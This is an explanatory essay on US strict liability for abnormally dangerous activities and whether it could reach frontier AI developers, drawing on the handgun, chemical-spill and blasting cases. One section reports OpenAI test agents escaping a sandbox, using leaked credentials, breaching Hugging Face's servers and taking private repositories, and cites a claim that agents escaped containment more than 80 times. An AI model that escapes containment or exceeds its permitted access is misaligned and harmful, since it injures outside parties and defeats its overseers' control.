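# Strict liability for frontier AI: extension by courts or enactment by legislatures

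## What strict liability is, and two ways a state could apply it to frontier AI

Strict liability is a rule that makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. It is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money. In the United States each state has its own tort law. Most of it is common law, meaning law that judges make by deciding cases, and a state legislature can change it by statute. In most accident cases the injured person has to prove that someone was careless. Courts keep strict liability for a short list of situations, among them the abnormally dangerous activity: one, such as blasting with dynamite, whose high risk care cannot remove. (Older cases use the word "ultrahazardous" for much the same idea.)

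Some law professors want to add the development of frontier AI to that list. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies train. A state's courts could make the change by ruling that developing such models is an abnormally dangerous activity, or its legislature could pass a statute that makes developers strictly liable.

### One accident, three kinds of claim

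Suppose a contractor is blasting rock for a road tunnel. A piece of debris flies over the fence and breaks a passer-by's leg.

The ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The passer-by has to prove that the contractor did something a careful blaster would not have done, such as using too much explosive or leaving off the heavy mats that hold debris down. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that breaching a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, as is departing from industry practice. If the contractor took reasonable care and the rock still hit the passer-by, the passer-by loses the claim and pays the hospital bill.

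A products liability claim would instead be against the company that made the explosive. The passer-by would have to prove a defect, such as a manufacturing fault in the detonator, an unsafe design, or the lack of a warning that blasters needed. Lawyers often call this body of law "strict" too, but Van der Merwe and colleagues think it more accurate to call it a mix of standards, some close to negligence, that varies from state to state. In 2024 they also found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object.

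Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the passer-by sues the contractor and mainly has to prove that the blasting caused the broken leg. The mats no longer affect whether the contractor is liable. Duke law professor Keith Porcaro points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that blasting is necessary for tunnels and mines, but some risk remains that debris will land where nobody expected it. Strict liability makes the contractor pay for the harm when that happens.

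Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting noise frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting dangerous.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects which decisions a company has reason to think about. *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability for AI, illustrates this with a car accident. A court hearing a negligence claim will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a negligence rule gives the tunnel contractor a reason to blast carefully, but little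 reason to consider digging part of the tunnel by machine instead. Under strict liability, the contractor pays for every injury that blasting causes, and so has a reason to compare the two methods.

### From a flooded coal mine to the Restatements

The American doctrine goes back to an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*. Rylands owned a mill in Lancashire and hired contractors to build a reservoir for it. The contractors failed to seal disused mine shafts beneath the site. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not known about the shafts or been careless himself. An appeal court held him liable anyway in 1866, on the principle that people who bring onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at their peril. The House of Lords upheld the judgment in 1868, and Lord Cairns confined the principle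 to "non-natural" uses of land.

American courts were slow to follow. Several rejected the rule in the 1870s, partly out of worry about its effect on industry, though most states later accepted some version of it. The versions in use today owe a good deal to the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. The Institute publishes the Restatements, summaries of common-law rules that are influential but bind only where a court adopts them. Its first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, used the term "ultrahazardous". The Second Restatement changed the term to "abnormally dangerous", and in section 520, published in 1977, the Institute gave judges six factors to consider:

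- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it goes on;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

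A judge weighs these together. An activity need not meet all six, though one alone will not usually be enough.

The Third Restatement's test, set out in section 20 and published in 2010, is shorter. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter of common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. Many state courts still use the older six-factor test, so the same activity could in principle qualify as abnormally dangerous in one state but not in another.

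Under both Restatements, the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies. In negligence cases, by contrast, the jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. The judge decides here because the question concerns a whole category of conduct. If different juries could reach different answers about blasting, contractors could not know which rule applied. The jury still decides whether the activity caused the injury and how much money the plaintiff should get. Because the classification is a question of law, an appeal court can decide it afresh, and a ruling by a state's highest court on the state's common law binds every other court in that state.

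Judges have used this power sparingly. They have refused to impose strict liability on handgun makers, for instance, but have imposed it on a few activities such as hauling gasoline by truck.

### The two routes

Before a court can extend strict liability to frontier AI, someone who has suffered harm has to sue, claiming that the developer was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer will ask the judge to dismiss the claim, and whichever side loses can appeal. The question is settled for the state only once its highest court has decided it. Federal courts can also hear tort suits between parties from different states, but they apply state law, and if the state's highest court hasn't decided the question, they have to predict how it would.

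The vast majority of viable tort claims end in a settlement, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and those that reach a final judgment often take several years and sometimes decades. A settlement may compensate the victim, but it gives later courts no ruling to follow.

Fear of future harm is not usually enough to start the process either. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit by Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who wanted OpenAI's products kept out of Hawaii until the company could show it had adequate safety measures. Hunt warned of dangers including lost jobs and misinformation, but the judge found these harms too speculative and saw nothing to show that they would affect Hunt differently from other residents. Hunt therefore lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. The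 judge let Hunt amend and refile four of the five claims.

When a court recognises a new abnormally dangerous activity, the ruling normally applies to the injury in the case before it and to other past injuries for which people can still sue, whereas a new statute ordinarily does not apply to past injuries. A developer could thus owe damages under a rule that no court in the state had announced when the harm occurred. The court's ruling will also be roughly limited to the facts of the case. If the case concerns an AI agent that broke into a computer network during testing, later judges will have to decide whether the same rule covers a model that a customer misused a year after its release.

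A legislature can act before anyone gets hurt. Its statutes usually apply only to harm after they take effect, but they can settle in advance many questions that courts would answer one lawsuit at a time. Legislators can define a frontier AI developer by the computing power or money used to train a model. They can list the kinds of harm that count, including purely financial loss, and they can cap the total a company might owe or require it to carry insurance. A judge deciding one injury claim cannot practically set up an insurance scheme for an industry. Congress capped liability for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which, as Weil notes, plants are liable for radioactive releases only up to a set amount. Drafters have already produced a model state bill for AI and several other bills.

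A state can use both routes. After a court rules, the legislature can overturn the ruling for future cases or write it into a statute with clearer boundaries. If the legislature does nothing, courts continue to decide the question under common law.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of the discussion about AI and strict liability relied on hypothetical examples. Then OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

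OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, able to take long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had put them in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began getting out on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test problems, found Hugging Face users' login credentials visible online, and broke into the company's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

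Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. The attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20 and announced this the next day.

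OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but the harm did not come from anything Hugging Face had bought from OpenAI. Hugging Face had no part in the tests and no say in how OpenAI ran them. Tort law matters most for victims who, like Hugging Face, had no chance to bargain over who would bear the risk.

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, much of the argument would be about OpenAI's precautions. By OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alarm on July 5, the company took the compromised service offline, added protections, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, a day before the agents began getting out again. A jury could see this as careless, or as a reasonable response to a problem that nobody yet understood. Under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity,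 the jury would not need to decide whether OpenAI was careless, since OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the intrusion.

Hugging Face would face a different difficulty on that claim, because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries to people and damage to property, and stolen data is neither in the usual sense. Porcaro concedes that the claim is no "slam-dunk" for this reason, even though he considers the incident a perfect example of why advanced AI should count as ultrahazardous. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine to cover data theft. A statute could cover it expressly.

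The lawsuits that followed have taken other approaches. In late September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That statute removes one defence but does not make developers strictly liable. In November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four more developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not compensation, as its title indicates.

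California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law. Much of its argument is about fault. The state contends that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous.

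Florida came closer in June, before the incident, when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT and included a strict liability claim, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The term "strict liability" can mislead, because lawyers also use it for products liability. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, the two strict liability counts are for defective design and failure to warn.

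As of early December 2026, news coverage and legal commentary mention no court ruling on an abnormally dangerous activity claim against an AI developer, although an unreported trial court order could exist. The Hawaii decision comes closest, but Hunt had not made that claim. Porcaro expects that someone eventually will, perhaps over a data breach or a scam.

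## Why courts refused strict liability for handgun makers

In the early 1980s, shooting victims and their families asked several American courts to treat the sale of handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity. They sued gun makers because the people who had fired the guns could rarely pay damages. Someone might sue an AI developer for the same reason after a criminal misuses its model. One federal judge let a handgun claim go ahead in 1983, but appeals courts soon rejected the theory. Only some of their reasons would help an AI developer.

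### A claim goes ahead in Louisiana

On April 4, 1981, Willie Watson kidnapped, robbed and raped Kathy Newman, a medical student in New Orleans, and then shot her dead. Her mother, Judie Richman, sued Charter Arms, which she said had made the gun. The company asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without a trial.

In *Richman v. Charter Arms Corp* (1983), Judge Mentz threw out the products liability claim, partly because every buyer knows that a handgun can be a murder weapon. Applying the Second Restatement's six factors, he then found that Richman had an arguable case for calling the sale of handguns to the general public abnormally dangerous. The possible harm was plainly grave. Richman accepted that Charter Arms could reduce the risk by selling only to buyers such as police forces and sporting clubs, but argued that no amount of care would help much while it sold to the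 general public. On common usage, Mentz reasoned that many people use cars, alcohol and table knives on an average day, but few use a handgun except when committing a crime or facing one. Richman also argued that handgun sales had no value. Mentz disagreed because they create jobs and let some people defend themselves, but he didn't think they were valuable enough to automatically rule out calling them abnormally dangerous.

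Mentz also considered who could best bear the cost of shootings. A gun maker can insure itself and raise its prices, which spreads that cost among gun buyers. He acknowledged that strict liability normally falls on whoever uses a dangerous thing, so a builder pays for damage from pile driving rather than the company that sold the pile driver. He thought handguns justified an exception because murderers, unlike builders, usually can't pay.

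Charter Arms replied that Watson, not the company, had caused Newman's death. Mentz answered that gun makers must expect some buyers to kill, just as car makers must expect some drivers to speed. He cited a Justice Department estimate of 22,000 handgun deaths a year, about half of them suspected suicides. Under Section 522 of the Second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable when a third person's unexpected carelessness causes the harm, but the American Law Institute expressly took no position on harm that a third person causes intentionally. Mentz left it to a jury to decide whether Watson's crime relieved the company of liability.

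He did not find Charter Arms liable. He denied summary judgment, which would have allowed a trial, and let the company appeal first.

### Four decisions against the theory

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, soon disagreed with him in *Martin v. Harrington and Richardson, Inc.* (1984). Two brothers with little or no money had killed one man and wounded another with a gun that its maker had apparently sold in the 1930s. Judge Pell held that Illinois courts would not make the manufacturer pay.

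The Fifth Circuit heard Charter Arms's appeal together with a claim by Joseph Perkins, who had been paralysed by a stray shot in a Louisiana bar. The judges asked the Louisiana Supreme Court to answer the question, but it declined, with two justices dissenting. Judge Wisdom then rejected both claims in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985).

In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), Maryland's highest court also refused to call handgun sales abnormally dangerous, but it made the sellers of some handguns liable on a new basis. The Tenth Circuit rejected a claim under Utah law in *Copier v. Smith & Wesson Corp.* (1998). Tanya Copier's former husband had shot her with a Smith & Wesson revolver and left her paraplegic, and her daughter continued the case after Copier died of her injuries.

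The table shows how much weight each court gave each reason. The weight matters because later courts can more easily disregard a remark that an earlier court did not need to reach its result.

| Reason for refusing | Pell, Illinois law | Wisdom, Louisiana law | Eldridge, Maryland law | Holloway, Utah law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous activity is using a gun, not making or selling it | Main reason | Enough on its own | Not needed | Main reason |
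| The doctrine covers only uses of land | Not used | Enough on its own | Main reason | Not needed |
| A third party's crime caused the harm | Supporting reason | Enough on its own | Not needed | Not a separate reason |
| Gun policy belongs to the legislature | Supporting reason | Added remark | Reason for refusing a new rule covering all handguns | Not used |

Only the Maryland decision came from a state's highest court. In the other three, federal judges had to predict what state courts would do, and that made them cautious. Judge Wisdom thought a federal court bound by Louisiana law should not make so large a change, whether or not a state court could. Copier had sued in a Utah state court, but Smith & Wesson moved the case to federal court. She then asked the federal judges to send the question to the Utah Supreme Court. Judge Holloway refused, even though no Utah court had decided it,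 because he saw little chance that Utah's judges would accept her theory. An AI developer sued outside its home state could often move the case to federal court too.

However, the federal judges seem to have guessed reasonably well. Holloway listed similar refusals by local appeal courts in Michigan, Louisiana, Texas and the District of Columbia.

### Making a gun and using one

Holloway gave the simplest version of the argument, holding that making handguns, as opposed to misusing them, met none of the Restatement's six factors. Copier was injured by her former husband firing the gun, not by Smith & Wesson manufacturing it. Utah's highest court had made the same distinction in a blasting case, where it considered the danger of using dynamite rather than of manufacturing it.

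Pell accepted that a claim about the *use* of a handgun would fit within Illinois law. He objected to treating a sale as an activity, because plaintiffs could then avoid proving a defect, which products liability requires. The plaintiffs in his case admitted that the gun was not defective. If they could instead call the sale an abnormally dangerous activity, the makers of knives, drugs, alcohol and tobacco would become insurers against the harm their products do.

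Wisdom found the same pattern in Louisiana, where courts had held blasters and pile drivers liable but never the manufacturers of explosives or piles. He also thought that Mentz, in considering common usage, should have asked whether companies commonly sell handguns, not whether people commonly use them. With about two million sales a year, the answer was clearly yes. He made this argument only in the alternative, in a footnote, because he had already held that the Restatement was not Louisiana law.

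The distinction determines who pays but doesn't explain why they should. Judge Cudahy, who sat with Pell, agreed that Illinois courts would reject the claim but pointed out that somebody always bears the cost of gunshot injuries. Strict liability would pass it to gun buyers through higher prices, while without strict liability it stays with the victims or society. Mentz had argued much the same. Wisdom probably gave the best reply, which is that the argument has no natural limit. Criminals who use knives, lead pipes or cars can't usually pay either, so by the same reasoning even the maker of a rolling pin could have to compensate people attacked with it.

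### Uses of land

Some states still confine this kind of strict liability to dangers that come from land, like the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Wisdom traced Louisiana's doctrine to articles of the state's Civil Code that limit what owners may do with their property. He found that every Louisiana decision imposing this kind of liability since 1971 had concerned land or buildings.

Maryland similarly limited strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to dangers connected with land. Eldridge gave the example of a petrol station whose tanks leak into groundwater, which might be abnormally dangerous in a crowded neighbourhood because the danger depends on where the tanks are. The danger of a robber's handgun has nothing to do with anyone's land, so Eldridge rejected the claim without deciding whether handguns satisfied the six factors.

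This would be a complete defence in a state that still requires a link to land, but Pell did not use it in Illinois and Holloway did not need it in Utah. Neither the Second nor the Third Restatement requires such a link.

### A third party's crime

The courts used the shooter's crime in two different arguments. Wisdom relied on a decision in which Louisiana's highest court refused to call the transmission of electricity over power lines ultrahazardous, because injuries from it almost always involve someone's substandard conduct. That court noted that victims or third parties did not often contribute to the harm in any of the activities already classed as ultrahazardous. Wisdom reasoned that handgun sales must fall outside the doctrine too, because the plaintiffs were complaining of guns that had ended up with criminals, not guns that had misfired or exploded.

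Pell argued that a gun maker cannot reasonably foresee that someone will use its product in a crime, so the crime breaks the chain of causation. Several courts had already reached this conclusion. But it is hard to reconcile with the number of shootings each year, and the next year Maryland's judges found that sellers of the cheapest handguns foresaw or should have foreseen crime. Wisdom's argument is stronger because it does not depend on whether the crime was foreseeable.

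### Gun policy

Illinois regulated handguns but let citizens own them. Judge Pell feared that strict liability would drive manufacturers out of business and so amount to "a handgun ban by judicial fiat". Judge Wisdom quoted the phrase with approval and noted that many of the plaintiffs' lawyers had publicly said that one of their main goals was gun control through the courts.

Mentz had already answered part of this objection. Louisiana's legislature had shown that it considered handgun sales reasonable by not banning them, but it had not decided whether sellers or victims should pay for the injuries. Blasting is also lawful, yet blasters are strictly liable for the injuries they cause. Mentz also noted that Charter Arms had offered no evidence for its prediction that gun makers would lose their insurance and might have to close, and Pell cited no evidence for his own prediction.

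### Maryland's court and legislature answer each other

Olen Kelley was working in a Maryland grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest with a cheap revolver designed by Rohm, a West German company. A federal judge asked Maryland's highest court whether state law made the company liable.

Eldridge first ruled out the existing kinds of strict liability. The abnormally dangerous activity claim failed because that doctrine covered only activities connected to land. The products liability claim failed because the gun had worked as intended. He compared the gun to a car. A driver can use a sound car to run someone over, but the car is defective only if something is wrong with it, such as a fuel tank that easily explodes in a collision.

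He then considered whether the court should create a new rule. He wrote that judges should not change the common law in a way that contradicts policy set by the legislature. Maryland's 1972 handgun statute restricted carrying guns in public but made exceptions for police, hunters, target shooters, permit holders and people protecting their homes or businesses. Strict liability for every handgun would conflict with the legislature's decision that some uses are legitimate.

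Eldridge thought "Saturday Night Specials" were different. These were cheap, short-barrelled, badly made handguns, easy to hide and too inaccurate for police work, sport or self-defence. Congress had restricted imports of such guns in 1968, and he found no Maryland statute that protected them. He concluded that their sellers knew, or should have known, that buyers would use them mainly for crime. As evidence, he cited a magazine report that a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary had recommended one model to shops near a "ghetto area".

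The court therefore made everyone in the supply chain, from manufacturer to retailer, strictly liable to innocent people whom criminals shot with Saturday Night Specials. A victim's carelessness would not be a defence, but people who had taken part in the crime could not claim. A judge would first check that the gun had enough of the typical features, and small size alone would not qualify it. A jury would then decide whether it was a Saturday Night Special. The court left that question about Kelley's revolver to the federal trial.

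Eldridge also reduced the surprise for sellers. He applied the new rule to Kelley's own case, but for later shootings he limited it to guns that shops first sold to the public after the decision. Courts can therefore soften a new rule's retroactive effect.

Gun-owner groups attacked the ruling. The Christian Science Monitor reported in October 1985 that Warner of the National Rifle Association rejected a comparison with bars that serve drunk customers. Warner argued that bartenders can see who is drinking, while gun makers cannot know who buys their guns or what the buyers will do with them.

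The legislature replied in 1988 with an act whose title includes both a ban on making and selling certain handguns and a "Prohibition of Strict Liability", according to *Handguns* (1988), the Maryland State Administrative Board of Election Laws' certificate of the text that went to voters. The act set up a board to decide which handguns companies could make and sell in the state. Gun control opponents collected 35,254 valid signatures, about 2,200 more than they needed to force a referendum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maryland to Vote on Handgun Control Law* (1988). The National Rifle Association put more than $4 million into the repeal campaign and lost by 58% to 42%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NATIONAL ELECTION RETURNS*. The result gives little idea of what voters thought about liability, because they had to keep or reject the whole act, which the newspaper described as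 a ban on cheap handguns.

FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Public Safety § 5-402* gives the current rule, under which nobody is strictly liable for injuries from a third person's criminal use of a firearm unless they conspired in the crime or wilfully helped bring it about. The section does not otherwise change the law on abnormally dangerous activities, so Maryland's judges can still develop it for other industries. Congress gave gun makers broader federal protection from liability in 2005.

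The legislature largely agreed with the court that cheap handguns were a problem, but chose a different remedy. Eldridge's rule would have left juries to classify guns one lawsuit at a time, after someone had been shot. A board could instead publish a list of permitted handguns in advance, and the state could stop the sale of all others. Some evidence suggests that this worked. *Design Safety Standards for Handguns in Maryland*, published by the gun control group Giffords, cites a 1999 study of police requests to trace crime guns. The study found that a model banned in Maryland was more than twice as likely to turn up in requests from 15 other large American cities as in those from Baltimore, although a comparison between cities cannot rule out other causes.

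Victims got less from the exchange because the sales ban in the Maryland General Assembly's *Article – Public Safety* covers only handguns made after January 1, 1985, and a person shot by a criminal has no strict liability claim, regardless of when the handgun was made.

### When the misused product is an AI model

If a criminal used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would argue that the dangerous activity was the hacking, not building or selling the model. A court that followed Holloway would probably agree. The argument fits best when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because it has then given up control of the model, as a gun maker gives up control of a gun it sells.

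Many developers instead run their models on their own computers and process their customers' requests. The hospital could argue that such a developer took part in the use, which matters because Wisdom's test is whether the defendant was directly engaged in the activity that caused the injury. Warner's point about gun makers would also be weaker, since a company that handles every request has at least some means of noticing what its customers are doing.

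The distinction between use and sale and the argument about a third party's crime would not help a developer whose own tests cause the harm. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outside criminal was involved. The land limit could still defeat such a claim in a state that keeps it.

If an outsider did commit the crime, Wisdom's argument would apply to AI as readily as to guns. Pell's would be less reliable because it depends on the crime being unforeseeable. A developer that has tested its model's hacking ability would struggle to claim it never expected anyone to use the model for hacking.

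The worry about where liability would stop is at least as serious for general-purpose models as for handguns, because people can use the models for almost anything. Maryland's short-lived exception would not cover them, because it depended on a product having almost no legitimate use. The exception would better fit a program sold mainly to fraudsters.

The reasons that depend most on facts about guns are the right to bear arms and the detailed statutes on who may own or carry one. A developer could point to laws that regulate frontier AI without banning it, but a court could give Mentz's reply that permission to do something does not decide who pays for the damage. Common usage could even count against developers. Wisdom asked about selling handguns instead of using them, which helped gun makers because sales were so common. Many people use AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier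 models, so asking about training instead of use would make the activity look uncommon.

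## Chemical shippers, and the activities courts did add

In the handgun cases, judges could blame the criminal who pulled the trigger, so cases in which nobody meant any harm give a better idea of how judges treat dangerous accidents. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a tank car leaked a poisonous chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad that cleaned up the spill wanted the company that had shipped the chemical to pay, even if it had not been careless. A trial judge agreed in 1987, but an appeals court reversed his ruling in 1990. Courts in other states had already imposed strict liability for fumigating a building, hauling gasoline and spraying crops from the air, and one of those courts added fireworks displays in 1991.

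### A leaking tank car

On January 2, 1979, American Cyanamid loaded about 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased tank car at its plant in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, which is used to make acrylic fibres, is poisonous, catches fire easily and can cause cancer. The Missouri Pacific Railroad took the car north to the Blue Island yard of the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a local switching line, where a third railroad was due to collect it for the trip to New Jersey. About four hours after the car arrived, two yard workers saw liquid pouring out of the bottom of it.

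According to Judge Moran's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), Cyanamid's seal on the box that held the valve control was unbroken, but the valve inside was open, with one nut missing and another loose. An old weld on the outlet pipe had also snapped. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. Groundwater under the yard contained 8,000 parts per million of the chemical, and Illinois considered anything above 10 highly unsafe. The clean-up cost the switching line $981,022.75.

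The switching line sued Cyanamid for both negligence and strict liability, but asked for judgment without a trial only on strict liability. Moran wondered why, since a company that ships a toxic liquid in a car with a loose valve looks careless. He still ruled for the switching line on strict liability. He gave most weight to the location, because a spill beside a residential neighbourhood does far more harm than one in open country. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was a matter of common usage because companies did it almost every day. Moran replied that common usage depends on how many people do something, not on how often they do it, and that very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile.

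### Posner's reversal

Cyanamid appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which had rejected the Illinois handgun claim six years earlier. Twelve trade groups, including the Chlorine Institute and the American Petroleum Institute, took part as friends of the court. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), Judge Richard Posner held that Cyanamid's shipment was not an abnormally dangerous activity, so the railroad was left with its negligence claim, which it had not pressed.

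Posner explained the doctrine through a New York case, *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a hot-air balloonist crashed into a vegetable garden and the crowd that rushed to help trampled the crop. Balloonists of the time could not prevent such landings by being careful, but they could fly outside the city or not fly. Law professor Alan Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, quotes Posner's conclusion that strict liability encourages people to try "relocating, changing, or reducing" an activity when greater care would be futile. Posner therefore started with the Second Restatement's third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and saw no need to depart from negligence if it can.

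He thought care would have prevented this leak, because acrylonitrile does not corrode valves and the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible. Someone, he thought, had been careless, whether Cyanamid, the Missouri Pacific, the switching line itself, the company that owned the car, or several of them. The chemical had not exploded, so the evidence for a negligence trial had survived.

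Moving the activity elsewhere looked impractical. American railroads meet in big cities, and a detour around Chicago might be longer and use worse track, which could make an accident more likely. Posner suggested that the houses might be the inappropriate use of the land and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport.

Posner also doubted that the railroad had sued the right company. The railroad argued that moving acrylonitrile through a city was abnormally dangerous, not that making it was, and Cyanamid was the shipper rather than the carrier. Shippers can specify a route, but Posner did not expect them to become experts on railroads. Suing a carrier would also have been difficult, because the Second Restatement exempts common carriers from strict liability when they have a legal duty to accept dangerous cargo. Posner conceded that Cyanamid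 had done more than most shippers by leasing, maintaining and loading the car, but neither the railroad nor Moran had relied on those facts.

The argument about shippers would carry less weight for AI. A chemical company may know little about track conditions, but a developer often knows more about its model's dangerous abilities than the business that buys access to it. The argument about care is harder to answer, but it is incomplete, because an accident can be preventable even when the victim cannot prove who failed to prevent it. Posner named four parties that might have been at fault, and a homeowner with a poisoned well would have had to work out which of them to blame.

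Sykes considers the result sensible but thinks the court could more comfortably have dismissed the claim on the ground that the switching line had accepted the risk. The line was in the same business as the companies that had moved the car, and it collected a small fee for the use of its tracks. On that reasoning, the decision would have little bearing on a victim who had no dealings with the defendant.

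The opinion has also attracted much harsher criticism. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023), an essay in the Connecticut Law Review, calls Posner's reasoning deeply flawed and blames it for making courts too reluctant to use the doctrine. The essay describes the opinion as enormously influential, and most American torts casebooks include it. However, the opinion only predicts Illinois law and binds no state court. Saul Levmore notes in *Richard Posner, the Decline of the Common Law, and the Negligence Principle* that Posner never had the chance to shape tort law from a state bench.

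### Gasoline, poison gas, crop spray and fireworks

Carol House, aged 17, was driving home from her after-school job in Olympia, Washington, on November 22, 1967. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline broke away from its truck on the highway above her, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on her road. She drove into the spilled gasoline in the dark and died in the fire.

Her family sued the driver, Aaron Kuhlman, and the haulage company that owned the trailer. The defendants showed that Kuhlman had inspected the trailer that evening and that the company serviced it regularly. Two springs had broken, and there was evidence that no inspection could have predicted the break. The jury found for the defendants. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court reversed that result and ordered a trial on damages alone. Justice Hale, writing for the court, reasoned that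 care cannot protect the public from hidden metal defects or other people's mistakes when thousands of gallons of gasoline travel at highway speed. He also relied on the difficulty of proof, since a gasoline fire usually destroys the evidence of its cause.

The family's lawyers had not asked for strict liability. They had appealed only on whether the judge should have told the jury that it could infer carelessness from the accident itself. Two dissenting judges agreed that strict liability suited the facts but objected to deciding the case on a theory that nobody had raised. Justice Rosellini, joined by three others in the majority, added that a haulier can spread the cost among its customers. He would not have held the haulier liable if a careless driver had hit the truck.

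California's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948). A pest-control operator released hydrocyanic acid gas in the basement of a Sacramento building to kill vermin. The gas seeped into a pharmacy upstairs and overcame an employee who arrived in the morning to open it. The employee sued the operator. The court applied the First Restatement and gave weight to how deadly the gas was and how easily it could escape even a careful fumigator. Fumigators regularly used the gas, but because they were a small group, the court did not treat its use as common usage.

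In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), pesticide from a helicopter spraying a neighbouring farm drifted onto land in Washington where the Langans grew organic vegetables. They could no longer sell the crop as organic, and they sued the helicopter company, among others. Law professor Gerald Boston, in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999), treats the finding that nobody knew how to eliminate drift as the core of the decision. Drift depends on droplet size, the air the aircraft disturbs and the weather. The court recognised that pesticides are useful but thought the people who profited from the spraying should pay for the neighbours' loss.

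In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), a shell at a Fourth of July fireworks show at a fairground in Washington State flew sideways and exploded near the crowd. Two injured spectators sued the company that ran the show, which argued that following the state's safety rules would eliminate the high risk. The court replied that care could only reduce the risk, and noted that the legislature required at least $1 million of insurance or a bond for each show. The explosion had also destroyed the evidence of what went wrong. The court accepted that the fairground was a suitable place and that Independence Day fireworks had social value, but it still imposed strict liability.

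The company also blamed the shell's manufacturer. The court held that another party's carelessness excuses the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. This rule protects defendants less than the one Rosellini suggested in *Siegler*, and it would matter to an AI developer that blamed a careless customer.

### What the successful cases share

In *New Meadows v. Washington Water Power* (1984), decided between *Langan* and *Klein*, the Washington Supreme Court refused to hold a gas company strictly liable for an explosion. Mark Brown had tried to light an oil stove and set off natural gas that had leaked from a damaged pipe several blocks away. The explosion seriously injured him and destroyed the house he rented. A company laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged the pipe seven years earlier.

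| Case | Did the defendant control the danger at the time? | Was the victim an outsider? | Did the accident destroy the evidence? | Whom would strict liability cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Siegler*: liable | Yes | Yes, a passing driver | Yes | Bulk gasoline hauliers |
| *Luthringer*: liable | Yes | Yes, a worker upstairs | No | Fumigators using lethal gas |
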